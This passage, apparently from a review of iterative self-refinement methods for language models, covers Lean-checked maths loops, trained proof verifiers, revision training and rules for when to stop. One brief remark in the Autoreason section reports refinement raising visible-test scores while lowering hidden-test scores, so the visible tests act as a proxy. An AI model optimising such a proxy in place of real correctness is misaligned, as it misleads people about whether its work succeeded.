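*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a refinement loop around Lean. One model solves the problem in ordinary language, a second translates the problem and proposed answer into a formal statement, and a third writes a proof for Lean to check. If the proof fails, a judge decides whether the mathematics is wrong or the proof only needs a technical repair. In one example, the first solution contained π⁷ instead of π⁶, so the judge sent it back for a new derivation. If the error had been technical, the judge would have sent the proof back to the proof writer and left the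 answer unchanged.

Separating the two kinds of error protects correct answers because the loop revises the mathematics only when the judge attributes the failure to it. Lean also catches errors that a language model might overlook because they look plausible.

But Lean checks only the formal statement, which might not match the original problem. A translation could leave out a condition or add an assumption that makes the proof trivial. Magenta therefore uses another language model to compare the statement with the problem before the proof attempt begins. That model's errors can still affect the result, so Leang and colleagues call it a "soft certificate".

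In Magenta, correction guided by feedback did better than independent resampling on difficult problems. With four different models as the solver, the system reached 100% on 93 competition problems from AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. With K2-Horizon-7B as the solver, it solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. That solver has only 7 billion parameters, but the system also includes a 32-billion-parameter translator and other models.

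Leang and colleagues use a simple bound to show why informative feedback can make a long loop worthwhile. Suppose a question has A possible answers, and each failure lets the model rule out a share γ of those that remain. The number of failures before a verified answer is then at most

log A / log(1/(1 − γ)).

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If each failure ruled out half of the remaining answers, about ten failures would be enough to find the correct one. When the model is told only that its answer is wrong, it can rule out just that answer. This reasoning assumes that the model never returns to an answer it has ruled out, but models often do, even with exact feedback.

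### Searching for proofs with trained verifiers

Most of the best-known systems for writing proofs in ordinary language can't use Lean, so they need judges that can find gaps in an argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier rewarded for matching these scores could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing flaws, so Shao and colleagues also trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws existed.

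This helps protect correct proofs from needless edits. The verifier also supplied the generator's reward during training, and the generator learned to assess its own proofs by the same standard.

Shao and colleagues let their generator revise its proofs for 31 problems considered for the 2024 IMO until it gave each proof a perfect score or reached a limit on attempts. Average proof quality rose as they raised the limit from one attempt to eight. They measured quality with their own verifier, so errors it shared with the generator could have inflated the gain.

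Their strongest results came from a wider search, which began with 64 proofs of each problem. In each round, it did the following:

- The verifier analyzed every new proof 64 times.
- The system chose the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, favoring those that reported problems.
- The generator wrote one revised proof for each pair, and these joined the pool.

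The search stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The system fully solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. These marks are better evidence of the proofs' quality than the verifier's scores, though they don't show how much each round contributed.

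Keeping a pool of proofs prevents a bad rewrite from replacing a better proof. Each revision also starts from one proof and one analysis, so old drafts don't pile up in the prompt. Repeated checks reduce random errors in judging. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, 16 independent analyses will all miss it 19% of the time, and 64 will all miss it only 0.1% of the time. But repeated checks won't find a flaw that the verifier never recognizes. More checks also increase the risk of rejecting a good proof. If each check has a 1% chance of reporting a false flaw, a perfect proof passes all 64 only about half the time.

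Later systems kept this basic design. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) ran it for up to eight rounds, stopping early if a proof's average score was almost perfect. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) tested a version that returns the highest-scoring solution from any round. In research mathematics, Google's Aletheia uses a similar loop with separate roles for writing, checking and revising.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports entering one of these systems in the 2026 IMO. Three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote 384 proofs of each problem. If none passed all 16 checks, the system revised the best ones for up to eight rounds. A separate stage then scored each finalist 48 times, using a prompt designed for grading rather than feedback. The system earned 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold medal cutoff.

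Within 100 minutes, the system had found all the proofs it would submit, and the search then levelled off. Its internal verifier and a separate panel of models that scored the proofs afterwards both estimated a total of about 32 points. Both overrated the proofs of problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. Many checks and a second panel did not remove an error that the models shared.

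Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue after the deadline. In round 8, after more than eight hours, it found a better proof of problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave this proof four points out of seven. The verifier had not accepted it but had scored it higher than the submitted one. A search can therefore still improve after a long plateau, though the later rounds used another 890 GPU-hours and did not improve the result on problem 3.

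### Training a model to revise

Revision can also fail because the model has had little training in it. In *ARIES*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write a good answer both from the question alone and from the question plus a worse answer. The revision prompt allowed the model to discard the earlier answer and start again. In each retraining cycle, the model refined its own answers, and the training data paired better versions with worse ones.

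The table shows scores before and after three rounds of refinement. The score is how often a judge model preferred the answer to a reference answer on the first two tests, and accuracy on MATH. Iterative DPO is a similar training method that doesn't teach revision.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 33.5 → 27.8 | 29.6 → 23.7 | 36.7 → 36.3 |
| ARIES, after first training stage | 15.5 → 18.6 | 16.5 → 18.0 | 32.8 → 45.5 |
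| ARIES, final version | 46.8 → 63.3 | 38.0 → 50.3 | 48.7 → 50.1 |

Refinement helped the final ARIES model on all three tests and hurt the DPO model on the first two. The DPO model's drop on AlpacaEval 2 disappeared in the length-adjusted score, so shorter revisions may explain it. The ARIES model still gained 17.3 points on that score.

This training familiarises the model with drafts as input and teaches it what to do with a bad one. It doesn't give the model new information about whether an answer is right, which may explain why, in maths, the gain from refinement fell from 12.7 points to 1.4 as the model's first answers improved from 32.8% to 48.7%.

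### Letting the old version win

When no test or trained verifier is available, a loop can at least compare each rewrite with the text it would replace. In each round of *Autoreason* (SHL0MS, 2026), one copy of the model criticizes the current text, a second revises it, and a third combines the two versions. Three judges then rank the current text, the revision and the combination without knowing which is which. Each role uses a fresh conversation. The current text wins ties, and the loop stops when it wins two rounds in a row.

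This is meant to reduce unnecessary edits and the gradual growth of a document. It also keeps the judges from reading the criticism that led to a revision, which could bias them toward the revision. But the judges are still subject to the errors of the model they run on.

The table gives results for writing tasks. Seven judge models ranked the final texts and awarded points by rank. In the first row, the unrefined first drafts averaged 33.7 points.

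| Model and task | Autoreason | Critique and revise | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, average of three tasks | 42.0 | 16.3 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, average of five tasks | 27.8 | 22.4 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, system design | 7 | 31 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 500-word pitch | 30 | 10 | 35 |

Haiku 3.5 benefited most from Autoreason. Fifteen rounds of ordinary refinement shortened some of its texts by 59–70%, while Autoreason's texts grew longer. Autoreason still beat the first drafts on average when Haiku was also the judge, which suggests that keeping the old version as a candidate helps even when the judge is weak.

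Autoreason failed badly with the stronger Sonnet 4.6 on the system-design task. The judges nearly always preferred a new version, so the loop ran for 50 rounds without stopping, and its final text ranked last. Each change looked like an improvement when judged alone, but together they made the document worse. Strict limits on length and content helped. On three tasks with such limits, Autoreason won two with Sonnet 4.6, while ordinary refinement broke the word limits.

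SHL0MS also reports results on 150 programming problems. In this version, the model analyzed why its program had failed, then revised it using visible tests, with no contest between old and new texts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on hidden tests.

| Model | Autoreason | Critique and revise | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | 40 | 35 | 38 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
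| Sonnet 4 | 64 | 58 | 59 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 74 | 73 |

The lead for Sonnet 4.6 was not statistically significant, and there was no lead for Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4's results show how visible tests can become a proxy score. Compared with a single pass, ordinary refinement raised the model's visible-test score from 79% to 81% but lowered its hidden-test score from 59% to 58%.

*Autoreason* is a self-published paper in a code repository of the AI company Nous Research, with a software agent as co-author. It uses only language models to rate writing quality. Its appendix gives a Haiku 3.5 model name for the runs labelled Haiku 4.5. Choosing the best of six Haiku 3.5 programs scored 31%, lower than the 38% for a single pass. SHL0MS says the choice was close to random because most problems had only one visible test, but a random choice should do about as well as a single pass.

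The judges' rankings were also unstable. On a business-strategy task, all seven judges ranked Autoreason first of five methods, and critique and revise got 13 points out of 35. In a later three-way comparison on the same task, 15 rounds of critique and revise scored 16 out of 21, and Autoreason scored 15. Ninety rounds, which used about as many model calls as Autoreason, scored only 11. The paper is therefore useful evidence that unchecked rewriting can do harm, but weaker evidence that this contest is the best remedy.

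### Choosing which version to return

A loop that saves every version can return an earlier one instead of the last. In the rice-farm experiment, returning the third revision would have avoided the whole decline. But it is hard to recognize the best version without human scores.

A separate scoring stage, like the one Moshkov and colleagues used, makes the loop less likely to return a version that its own judge overrates, especially if the final judge uses a different model or method. Fresh context may also help, though earlier experiments on it gave mixed results.

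*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Han et al.) describes a method that lets a model decide whether, when and how to refine an answer while still writing it, which avoids rewriting a complete answer that is already good. With Qwen3-8B, the method used 41.6% fewer tokens than standard generation and improved accuracy by 8.2%.

### Deciding when to stop

For questions with right and wrong answers, another round is worthwhile while the expected repairs, which depend on CS, exceed the expected damage, which depends on CL, by enough to justify the cost. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's results on the BBEH multiple-choice questions show how to apply this rule. It started with 84.0% of answers right. One round repaired 4.0% of all answers and spoiled 2.9%, which gives

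- CS = 4.0/16.0 = 0.25
- CL = 1 − 2.9/84.0 = 0.965

Accuracy after that round was 85.1%. If the rates stay the same, a second round should repair about 3.7% of answers (14.9 × 0.25) and spoil about 2.9% (85.1 × 0.035). The expected gain is 0.8 points, and even unlimited rounds would raise accuracy only to about 88%.

The rates may change between rounds. If CS fell from 0.25 to below about 0.20 while CL held steady, the second round would spoil more answers than it corrected. GPT-3.5's CS fell by more than that over four rounds, although its CL rose. Testing the second round on questions with known answers would show whether it helps, but it would take roughly 4,000 questions for a gain of 0.8 points to be twice its standard error. Without such a test, one round is the safer choice here. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the SAT problems, a round corrected many answers and spoiled almost none, so the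 main reason to stop would be cost.

*LUCID* includes a practical version of this check, though it revises a judge's ratings instead of an answer. It skips revision if the judge's average error on expert-labelled examples is small. Otherwise, it revises the ratings, tests them on a fresh set of 100 to 500 labelled examples, and restores the old ratings if the average error has not shrunk. It restored them on a set of logic problems, where revision had lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 94.0%.

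The labelled examples should be new each round, because the highest of many scores on the same small set is partly luck. A second set, used only once at the end, gives a fairer estimate.

The size of the latest edit is a much poorer guide, because a tiny change can introduce a serious error and a loop may stop changing while errors remain. To make Sonnet 4.6's loop settle, SHL0MS required new versions to win by at least two points. The loop stopped after 15 rounds, but the final text scored only 23 out of 49 points, compared with 43 for ordinary critique and revision.
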